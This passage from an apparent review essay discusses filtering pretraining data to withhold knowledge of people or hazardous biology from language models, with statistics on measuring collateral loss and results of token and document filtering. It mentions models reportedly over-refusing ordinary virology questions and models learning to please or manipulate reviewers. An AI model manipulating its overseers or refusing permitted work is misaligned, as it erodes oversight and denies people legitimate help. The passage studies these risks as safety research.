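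Human checking also teaches the model about people. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant and Shah agree that a physics system learns little about people if reviewers judge only its results, and much more if they also judge how it reached them. Shah suggests ten times as much, but says the number is made up. The extra would be negligible for a sales system, which has to learn about people anyway. Developers of a restricted model would therefore have to choose between leaving its reasoning unsupervised and giving it some of the knowledge they wanted to keep out.

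A second model, trained on text about people, could check the answers instead. For the workshop, this would probably work. A fairly small model could flag dichloromethane as dangerous in a closed room, and its developer could limit its output to a yes or no, leaving little opportunity for manipulation. For a new compound, however, the second model would have to be about as capable in chemistry as the first, and it would also have been trained on text about people. The developer would then have built the kind of system the proposal was meant to avoid. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also gives theoretical grounds for thinking that a separate filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful model. A second model could still be useful, because a filter that misses some requests in the worst case could still catch most ordinary dangers.

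### What counts as text about people

Before removing text about people, a developer has to decide what counts. Novels and diaries are easy cases, and news and history are mostly about what people did and why. Medical text is harder to classify, because a report on a drug trial may mention patients who stopped taking the drug when it made them sick. Even code can contain evidence of how people behave. A programmer may leave a comment warning others not to delete a strange-looking function because the accounting staff rely on it. Even if the developer removed that comment, a program that rejects "123456" as a password would still be evidence of how people choose passwords.

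Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them. Paul Christiano makes a related objection in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Human-made objects reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them, so it seems inevitable that some information will leak. He compares the approach to "security through obscurity", because its safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner.

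Hazardous biology facts are rare, which makes them easier to filter out, but common knowledge about people is probably much harder to remove. If 10,000 documents show that people get angry when someone cheats them, a filter with 98% recall still misses about 200. A developer might do better to include only approved sources, such as mathematics and code, though the model could lose technical competence as well.

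It would also be hard to check whether the removal had worked. A second program could be trained to extract facts about people from the model's internal states, but its correct answers wouldn't prove that the facts came from the model if the program already contained them or learned them during its own training. Psychological tests are another option. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, argue that safety testing should measure how well models understand other minds. They found that this ability had not improved as much as reading comprehension across a series of open-weight models. A restricted model should do badly on such tests, but perhaps only because it couldn't follow a story about people.

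A narrower filter would be easier to define. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (Millidge, 2023) proposes removing only text that could teach a model how it works or how people detect and control dangerous AI. Much of this text is in a few places, such as machine learning papers and AI safety forums. Millidge remarks that an AI that knows nothing is "very safe, but also useless", but expects this smaller cut to make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability. But the model would still know a great deal about people, so it could still learn to please its reviewers and would keep much of its ability to manipulate them.

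### Proposals and experiments since 2025

No published study appears to compare a capable language model trained without text about people to a matched model trained with it. Models trained without such text exist, but they can do very little. The largest model in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) has 3.08 billion parameters and was trained only on artificial mathematics. According to the paper, it has no abilities outside that narrow subject and poses no risk of misuse.

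*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on the cost of such a restriction. In experiments on an artificial task, networks sometimes needed broad training data to learn a narrow skill, because that skill depended on simpler ones that the broader data taught. If some engineering skills depend in this way on abilities that a model learns from stories or conversation, removing those sources could damage the engineering skills too, but the experiments don't test for such a dependence. The paper also found that a skill is often not confined to parts of a network that a developer can cut out, so a developer who trains on everything may not be able to cleanly remove the knowledge of people afterwards.

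The non-profit LawZero is pursuing a rival approach that keeps text about people. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the training data would present measurements, the output of executed code and proven mathematics as facts, and everything else as statements that someone made in a particular context. If a forum user wrote that dichloromethane was harmless, the model would learn that the user had written this, and would have to weigh the claim against other evidence. Such a model could estimate the danger to someone in the workshop. It could also learn what persuades people, so its safety would depend on having no goal that persuasion would serve.

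## Whether standard benchmarks would show the loss

Most reports of little or no collateral loss rely on a model's accuracy on a few public benchmarks. These benchmarks would probably reveal whether a filter had damaged the model's abilities in most areas. They are much worse at revealing a loss in one field or in an ability that none of the questions cover, which are the losses critics of filtering expect.

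### Losses hidden by averages

Suppose a filter lowers a model's scores in high-school and college biology by 20 percentage points each and does no other harm. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, the average falls by:

(2 × 20) ÷ 57 = 0.7 points

If the model scored 45% in both subjects before, it is now guessing at school biology, but its overall score has barely moved.

Kaplan (2026) met this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, some of the separate scores changed but the overall score did not.

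An average score also depends on the mix of questions. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, sorted the questions of 19 benchmarks into groups and measured how evenly 36 models performed across them. When they thinned out the groups with too many similar questions, scores on the uneven benchmarks changed significantly. Scores on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research, shifted substantially.

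The obvious remedy is to report each subject separately, as Chen's and O'Brien's teams did for some of the biology questions. But a single subject has far fewer questions than the whole test, so chance affects its score more.

### How many questions a test needs

If two models answer separate random samples of questions, the number each must answer is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

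Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' true scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 50% to 48% takes about 9,800 questions per model. MMLU's high-school and college biology sections have about 450 questions in total, enough to detect only a fall of about 9 points.

Researchers can do better by giving both models the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and a paired comparison stops that shared difficulty from adding noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that reduces to this when each model answers each question once:

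*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the fall to detect and *v* is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that *v* is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), about half what it would be if each model answered a separate sample of questions. Detecting a two-point fall then takes about 4,900 questions, and 450 questions can detect a fall of 6.6 points. Two models that differ only in a filter may agree more often than most pairs, which would reduce both the number of questions needed and the size of the fall that 450 questions can detect.

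In a paired comparison, even the full MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, could reliably detect only a fall of about 1.2 points or more. A collapse in school biology would lower the average by 0.7 points, which is too little to detect reliably.

When a model's answers vary between attempts, researchers can also average several attempts. Wang calculates that pairing and averaging reduce the smallest statistically significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 11 points with separate samples to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging doesn't help with multiple-choice questions if researchers only record the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, because that option doesn't change between attempts.

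### Weak models have little to lose

A model that already scores near chance on a multiple-choice test can't score much lower after filtering, which researchers call a floor effect. The unfiltered model of Chen and colleagues scored only 8.7 points above chance on WMDP, so even a filter that removed all the relevant knowledge could not have lowered the score by much more than that. A floor effect can also hide the loss of harmless abilities. If a model barely understands immunology, a filter that removes every immunology paper will hardly change its score on an immunology test.

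Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for question-answering tests to show whether filtering worked. Even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on the relevant tests when trained on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to training on web pages chosen for their educational content.

Larger models can also be too weak for a benchmark to show the full loss. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the answer options in WMDP's biology questions, their unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 21 points above. So a filter that completely erased this knowledge would appear to do about twice as much damage to the Llama model.

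The strongest commercial models answer most MMLU questions correctly, but they could lose more advanced knowledge without scoring lower, because the test doesn't cover it.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

A model can also choose the right option without knowing the answer. Always picking the longest option, for example, scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. A model trained on filtered data can still use such shortcuts, which makes its loss of knowledge look smaller than it is.

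Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of *g*:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

If a filter reduces *k*, the share of questions whose answers the model knows, from 30% to 20%, the model has lost a third of its knowledge. If it guesses randomly among four options on the rest, its score falls from 47.5% to 40%. If its guesses are right 46% of the time, its score falls only from 62.2% to 56.8%. A researcher who assumes guesses are right 25% of the time would then report that the model lost about 15% of its knowledge, less than half the true figure.

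O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove this problem from WMDP. They showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. They dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models got right and kept the other 868 as a cleaner multiple-choice test. They also made a version without answer options, using 1,076 of the original 1,273 questions. The other 197 don't work in that form, for example because "all of the above" is an option.

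The table shows multiple-choice scores in per cent for the full test and for the two groups of questions.

| Model | All questions | The 405 dropped | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist in both stages | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Blocklist, then classifier in the final stage | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The strictest filter removed about half of the above-chance score in both groups of questions. If the unfiltered model had answered the dropped questions only by tricks such as comparing answer lengths, filtering out biology should not have lowered the score on them. These questions evidently test some knowledge too, perhaps because a model that knows biology can reject an absurd option without reading the question. Dropping them makes the test harder to game but also discards some useful evidence.

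The researchers cleaned only the test of hazardous knowledge and used MMLU in its standard form. Any shortcuts in MMLU's biology questions would make a filter seem less harmful to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology than it is.

Memorised answers can also hide a loss. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only pretraining, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers. If a filter removes biology papers but misses a web page with the test answers, the model may keep its score without the underlying knowledge. Conversely, a filter that removes the leaked answers would lower the score even if the model had lost little real ability.

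### Abilities missing from the published tests

Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues tested defensive abilities or free-form answers to biology questions. Rathi and Radford had a language model judge free-form replies to a set of everyday instructions, but they removed the medical questions from the set.

None of the three teams tested abuse detection or the repair of software vulnerabilities. None separately tested social reasoning, such as working out why a remark offended someone. O'Brien's team used HellaSwag, which includes everyday scenes with people, but a model can often pick the right continuation by knowing what usually happens next. Longpre and colleagues did test abuse detection and found clear losses under the strictest toxicity filter.

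O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much data may affect a model "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks".

Supporters of filtering can reply that standard benchmarks do respond to changes in the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes selecting training text to suit each of ten benchmarks. Each selection achieved the best score, or tied for it, on its own benchmark. Selecting for Winogrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, also improved LAMBADA but lowered MMLU. Supporters can add that no set of tests could cover everything, so a critic who expects a loss should name the task where it will appear.

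This is a fair demand, but the same experiment shows that a benchmark score depends mostly on text related to the benchmark's questions. A model could therefore get worse at repairing software without any change in its LAMBADA score.

Benchmarks also differ in how easily they reveal the effects of training data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora and checked whether small models could predict which corpora would be best for larger ones. Predictions for ARC Easy, a test of school science, were useful even with very little computing, but SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. A developer who added SocialIQA as an obvious test of social reasoning could therefore learn little from its accuracy score.

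### Measuring loss by subject

Text-prediction loss avoids some of these problems. It can show small changes in how well a model predicts each token of a document, even when the model's answer to a multiple-choice question stays the same. It also has no answer options for a model to exploit. A developer can measure it separately on held-out papers about immunology, genetics or any other field near the filter's target.

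Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop in MMLU biology scores. In smaller models, however, the loss on biology papers was precise enough to distinguish token filtering from document filtering.

*DETER* (2026), which studies a different way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, combines this measure with a second one called task loss. Task loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer when given the question. It rises when the model becomes less confident in the correct answer, even if that answer remains its first choice.

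Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested a similar score, which divides the loss on the correct answer by the answer's length in bytes. They measured signal as the spread of scores among models trained on different corpora, and noise as the random variation in one model's score near the end of training. Switching from accuracy to this score raised the ratio of signal to noise from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 5.5 to 48.0 on SocialIQA. SocialIQA's weakness therefore seems to come partly from how researchers score it.

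Accuracy still matters, because a user may not notice that a model has become slightly less confident in a correct answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) recommends answer probability for models of about 2 billion parameters, but finds that accuracy becomes more informative as models improve. A study of a strong model should report both accuracy and answer probability.

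### Adding defensive tasks

Low text-prediction loss doesn't show that a model can do useful work, so a developer also needs to test the model on tasks chosen to fit the filter. The table lists some possible tasks.

| Text removed | Harmless ability to test | Defensive ability to test |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | Explaining an unexpected result in immunology | Recognising a dangerous request; interpreting an outbreak report |
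| Computer security | Debugging ordinary programs | Repairing a vulnerability; reconstructing a break-in |
| Toxic language | Understanding slang and ordinary writing by minority groups | Detecting disguised abuse |
| Text about people | Designing a tool for someone with a stated need | Noticing that a technical answer would injure someone |

A program can score a software repair by checking that the attack now fails and that the software still works. Free-form biology answers need an expert or another language model to judge them. Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still measure a change, because its errors largely cancel out if it makes the same ones for both models. The errors wouldn't cancel out if the judge lacked the knowledge that the filter removed.

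The questions should also be reasonably independent, because ten questions about the same outbreak provide less evidence than ten about different outbreaks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error.

Kaplan also checks whether a test works before relying on it. A null test compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. To find how large a change the test can detect, Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice and varied the harmful share from none to all. To check a test of a filter in the same way, a developer could remove a tenth, a quarter and half of the ordinary immunology papers from a small corpus. If scores barely changed when half were removed, a good score under a real filter would be little evidence that the model had kept its knowledge of immunology.

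### Showing that a loss is small

A statistically insignificant fall in score doesn't prove that a filter is harmless, because a test with few questions can miss a large loss. In an equivalence test, the developer instead first states the largest acceptable change, then has to show that the true change is very probably smaller. Maiwald and colleagues did this for non-viral proteins, with a margin of 0.02 nats.

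MMLU's 450 biology questions are too few for such a test with a margin of two points. Even if the two models had identical scores, the usual 90% range for the true difference would run from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 3.9. A developer would need about 5,400 questions in a paired comparison to have an 80% chance of passing when the filter does no harm.

Adding questions to a benchmark can't remove the variation between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues trained three copies of each of their largest models and found that, for some corpora, the standard deviation was as high as two points on most tasks. With that much variation, reliably detecting a two-point fall would take about 16 runs with the filter and 16 without. At the model size O'Brien and colleagues used, those 32 runs would take about 500,000 processor-hours, which would cost $2 million at $4 an hour. If the standard deviation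 were one point, about four runs of each kind would be enough.

Developers can repeat training runs with less compute by using smaller models, provided that those models know enough for a loss to show. Heineman and colleagues also found that how much a model's score varies near the end of one run is a good guide to how much scores vary between runs. A developer who can train only one large model of each kind can therefore use the variation within a run to estimate how big a loss the comparison might have missed.

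## Whether more precise filters avoid the loss

Filters often discard harmless text only because it is in the same document as text they target. Suppose a 1,000-token article on gardening includes 50 tokens on treating an infected cut. A document filter must keep or discard all 1,000 tokens, while a token filter removes only the 50. Rathi and Radford tested how much this precision helps, with medicine as the target capability and biology as the neighbouring one.

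About 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, contain some medical tokens. In 37% of documents, more than a tenth of the tokens are medical, and the other 40% or so contain only a few. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. The document filter therefore removed about as much nonmedical text as medical text, and it left in the medical tokens scattered through other pages.

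Of their two methods, loss masking keeps medical tokens in the text but leaves them out of the training loss:

training loss = sum of *mᵢ* × (−ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*, and *mᵢ* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the gardening article, 50 terms drop out of the sum and 950 remain. But if the article mentions amoxicillin, the model still uses that word to predict what follows, so it may learn something about how people use it. Removal prevents this by replacing the word with a placeholder.

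### Results for medicine and biology

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage to medicine as a slowdown:

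slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model would need for the same loss

A slowdown of 10 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the computation. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both figures grew with model size.

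The 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If every tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown about 17% higher. The 7,000-fold figure is also probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the series.

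The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice medical exams from India and the United States. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology, near the boundary with medicine, and had no effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. The biology result comes from MMLU's two biology sections, which have too few questions to rule out a loss of several points.

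The difference was easier to see in free-form answers to common health questions, which a language model graded. Models trained with token filtering gave correct answers far less often than the unfiltered model. The paper gives the difference as ten times in one place and up to twenty times in another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model correctly answered that botulism comes from food, but named the wrong bacteria. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant a low temperature. On everyday instructions, the filtered models' answers were only very slightly worse than the unfiltered model's, in a single run.

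### Making the labels

A token filter needs a label for each token, which is much harder to get than a label for each page. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. The one they used had about 16,000 features and was built for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After dropping unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.

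They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded unusually strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that drew any response from these features, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

This process took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they used its output to train a smaller classifier. The classifier combines two models of 224 million parameters, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, and had an F1 score of 0.89 on web text. Their document classifier scored 0.94 on the easier task of judging whole pages, but it was the worse filter.

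Less detailed labels may be good enough. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the token classifier trained on those labels filtered only slightly less well. Such labels would help in a field where no one has found suitable features. But in every case, the models that supplied the labels were far more capable than the models being trained. A developer training the most capable model yet would have no stronger model to label its data.

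### Correcting for label errors

To see how much mistakes matter, the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right about a share *a* of tokens and they flip a share *r* of its labels, the new error rate is:

error = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

With *a* at 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases made the filter much less effective, though further increases mattered less once the error rate was high. Random flips may exaggerate the problem, because they put obvious medical terms back into the training text, while a real classifier mostly errs on borderline cases.

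A developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold, which catches more of the target but also removes more harmless text. *DETER*, which repeats part of this work, reports this trade-off for its own document classifier. In the highest-scoring 5% of the text, 94% of the documents were medical, but this portion contained only about half of all medical documents. Removing the highest-scoring 20% caught 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of the documents removed were harmless.

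Rathi and Radford argue that larger models can tolerate aggressive filtering because it removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and a large enough model can learn biology from what remains. In their experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter token filters separated medical knowledge from biology better as models grew. The stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, so the developer has to accept that loss or pay for a larger model.

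### A partial replication

*DETER* used its own medical labels and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Its document filter removed 20% of the text. Its token filter replaced 15% of tokens with a placeholder, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct exam answers, compared with no filter.

| Parameters | Medicine: document | Medicine: token | Biology: document | Biology: token | Other subjects: document | Other subjects: token |
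|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

Token filtering again hurt performance in medicine much more than document filtering did, but it also hurt performance in biology more. At the largest size, the token-filtered model typically gave each token of a correct biology answer about 36% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, compared with 64% for the document-filtered model. Rathi and Radford's accuracy scores showed at most a slight loss in biology, so accuracy may have hidden a real loss.

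For every point the two filters added to the loss in medicine, they added roughly a quarter to a third of a point in biology, and at each size the ratio was nearly the same for both. On this measure, token filtering looks stronger but not more precise.

This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal medical loss. A document filter that damaged medicine as much as the token filter did would have had to remove far more text, and its damage to biology might have risen steeply. Rathi and Radford also measured how well models predict biology papers, while these figures come from exam answers, some of which concern the human body and so are partly medical. Both teams trained each model only once.

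Another result from *DETER* supports the complaint about document filters. In the 113-million-parameter models, document filtering raised the loss on biology abstracts about 1.3 times as much as it raised the loss on medical papers. A filter could easily have this effect if it removes more harmless documents than medical ones and many of the harmless ones are about biology.

On ordinary web text, token filtering raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.06, while document filtering lowered it slightly. The increase may not reflect a decline in general ability, because the test pages had passed the document filter but still contained some medical words, which a token-filtered model would predict badly.

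### Recognising and refusing medical questions

Toxicity filters can make a model worse at detecting abuse, and a medical filter might similarly leave a model unable to recognise a medical question. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained a probe on each model's activations to distinguish medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

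They then trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

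Document filtering may fail partly because of how the model is trained to refuse. When the researchers replaced the written refusal with a single marker, the document-filtered model rarely refused everyday requests. The model trained with token removal still refused correctly most often.

Rathi and Radford argue that the filtered model can refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, because it only needs to distinguish the kind of text it trained on from the kind it didn't. This would explain why removal worked better than loss masking, since a model trained with masking still receives the medical words as input.

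The same shortcut probably wouldn't work for toxicity. A hateful remark such as "go back where you came from" consists entirely of words that appear in harmless text, so the words would be familiar even to a model trained without hateful posts. The model would have to interpret the remark in context.

If this explanation is right, a filtered model should struggle to tell one medical subject from another, because all of them are equally unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by using probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Models filtered by token, the more precise method, did substantially worse than the unfiltered model and also worse than models filtered by document. This result fits the explanation, but the test used only their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, so larger ones might do better.

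A defensive tool often has to distinguish harmless from harmful questions about the same subject. For example, a hospital might want an assistant that explains how a virus spreads on a ward but refuses to explain how to make it spread faster. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar would refuse both questions. Rathi and Radford's refusal test was much easier, because it only required models to separate health questions from everyday requests.

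Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied the harder case of a finished model, with 14 billion parameters, that already knew a great deal of biology. When they trained it only to refuse hazardous questions, it also refused 97 of the 166 ordinary virology questions in MMLU. They then trained another version on both the refusals and the hazardous answers, with the answers behind a special marker that the developer never uses in public service. That version refused only 33 (20%) of the virology questions, but it still refused 30% of them when it had to write its own answers.

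To test whether hazardous knowledge itself helps, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. They scored each resulting model as follows:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on ordinary virology ÷ refusal rate on hazardous biology)

A model scores 0 for selectivity if it refuses both kinds of question equally often, and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous kind. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

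This is evidence that removing knowledge can weaken a defensive ability, but the only support is a moderate correlation. All the models had the same unfiltered pretraining, and later training on wrong answers may affect a model differently from leaving text out of pretraining. Lee and colleagues also assume that the developer keeps the model on its own servers, so their method can't replace filtering for open-weight models.

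### The boundary between medicine and biology

The size of the collateral loss also depends on which topics the researchers count as the filter's target. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine largely on the topics in their medical exams. The definition includes virology, immunology and human physiology but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology and childcare. Losing knowledge of immunology therefore counts as a success in their study, though a developer filtering out text about dangerous viruses would probably count it as damage.

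The choice of test papers matters for the same reason. Rathi and Radford removed medical documents from their biology papers, then used their own labelling method to remove medical tokens from the rest. *DETER* left eight subjects out of its biology abstracts, including immunology, microbiology and neuroscience, because they were too close to medicine. These exclusions make it easier to measure how well a filter separates two fields, but they also leave out the subjects where a filter is most likely to do unwanted damage.

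Medicine is also an imperfect stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford chose it because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. Medicine fills a large part of an educational corpus, whereas the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged only about 1% of documents as hazardous biology. With so little text to remove, a document filter discards less useful material, so a token filter has less to save. But hazardous findings often appear in papers that also contain useful immunology, and a token filter could keep some of it.

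The filter's effect may not keep growing with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from material in its prompt. Their classifier also flags words about medicine, which aren't necessarily the words a model learns to practise it from. A passage on statistics with no medical terms might still help a model interpret drug trials.

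Computer security is likely to be even harder to filter precisely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists hacking and cyber defence as abilities so closely intertwined that it is unclear whether filtering can limit one without the other. A filter can remove a drug's name from a medical article and leave the rest of the sentence, but a line of code that fixes a flaw often reveals what the flaw was, so even a filter that worked one token at a time would have to remove the fix to hide the flaw.

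## What models lose without books, dialogue and social web text

Researchers can estimate what a model learns from text about people without building a filter for it. They train a model without a source that is rich in such text, like novels or chat logs, and see which abilities suffer. This method, called domain ablation, gives only a rough idea of what a model would lose if developers filtered out text about people, because models also learn grammar and geography from novels.

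### Leaving out one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues ran nine of these experiments in 2023, alongside their tests of toxicity filters. They sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and, for each group, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest of the Pile. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions, covering material from encyclopedia articles to school science.

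The table shows the percentage difference between each model's scores and those of a model trained on the whole Pile. Common Crawl is a broad collection of web pages, and OpenWeb consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The common-sense column covers three of the 27 question sets. In the last column, a negative number means less toxic output.

| Group removed | Share of data | All questions | Common sense | Toxicity detection | Toxic output |
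|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −8.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −1.2 | −5.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Other academic papers | 12.9% | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Legal text | 9.0% | −0.6 | −2.6 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9% | −1.4 | −5.8 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −6.5 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
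| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −4.4 | −0.4 | +4.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | −3.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Removing Common Crawl hurt question answering the most. Removing books did more than half as much damage, although they made up only about a quarter as much data as Common Crawl. Removing social web text appeared to help slightly.

However, the label "social" is misleading. The group contains film and YouTube subtitles, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, European Parliament proceedings, emails from the energy company Enron, and text from the technology site Hacker News, but nothing from the large social networks. People also quarrel, apologise and deceive one another in novels, news reports and court judgments, and the model trained without the social group still had all of those in its training data. Its slightly higher score is therefore very weak evidence about what a model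 would lose without text on social life.

The common-sense scores fell by 6.5% without books and 3.5% without the social group, but they also fell by 5.9% without biomedical papers and 5.8% without code and mathematics, which seem unlikely to be major sources of everyday common sense. The average fall across the nine models was 4.8%, and removing the social group did less damage than removing most of the others. The model trained on the whole Pile may have done unusually well on these three tests, which would make every other model look worse.

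Some of the results from these single training runs are hard to explain except by chance. For example, Longpre and colleagues tested models on contrast sets, which are existing questions changed slightly to make them harder. Removing Wikipedia from the training data raised the contrast-set score by 7.2%, even though the original questions came from sets that use Wikipedia text. If chance can produce a gain that large, it could also produce most of the common-sense losses.

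The groups also differ greatly in size, so a larger loss may only mean that more text was missing. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model without books trained on more of everything else. The experiment therefore compares each source with extra text from the other eight. A valuable source could still show little effect if the others contain similar material.

One of the three common-sense tests, SocialIQA, covers social reasoning, and the other two cover general everyday knowledge and physical common sense. Longpre and colleagues report only the average of the three, which fell 3.5% without the social group, so the SocialIQA score could have fallen by about 10% or not at all. They were unable to release the models, so outsiders can't test them.

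The results for toxicity detection are more consistent. Removing Common Crawl, OpenWeb or books lowered scores on all four detection tests, while removing the social group raised three of the four. The effects were small, with the average score above chance falling by about 3% without books and about 4% without Common Crawl. Removing books also reduced toxic output more than removing any other group. These results fit the view that models learn to recognise abuse from examples in their training data, and they suggest that many of those examples come from fiction and ordinary web pages.

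### Changing the topics of web pages

Removing a whole source such as Common Crawl removes cookery, chemistry and gossip all at once. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) instead sorted individual web pages by topic and format. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate it and ran the classifier over 200 billion tokens of web text. One of their 24 topics is Social Life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community.

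Pages labelled Social Life made up only 4.8% of the corpus, but many other pages are also about people. Entertainment, politics, literature, religion, and crime and law together made up another 28.8%. By format, 22.9% of the text came from personal blogs and 8.3% from comment sections. Removing only the Social Life pages would leave most of the web's text about human behaviour in place.

Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixtures of topics and used the results to predict which mixture would work best for MMLU, for HellaSwag, or for both. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the predicted mixtures, using the same amount of text each time. For comparison, they trained one more model on text chosen by the FineWeb-Edu quality filter and another on text chosen by DCLM-fasttext, a quality filter that favours text resembling conversations with GPT-4.

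| Training text | Share on Social Life | SocialIQA | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 4.8% | 49.9 | 57.5 | 30.3 |
| Topics chosen for MMLU | 0.1% | 48.8 | 52.7 | 32.3 |
| Topics chosen for HellaSwag | 6.1% | 47.6 | 60.1 | 30.1 |
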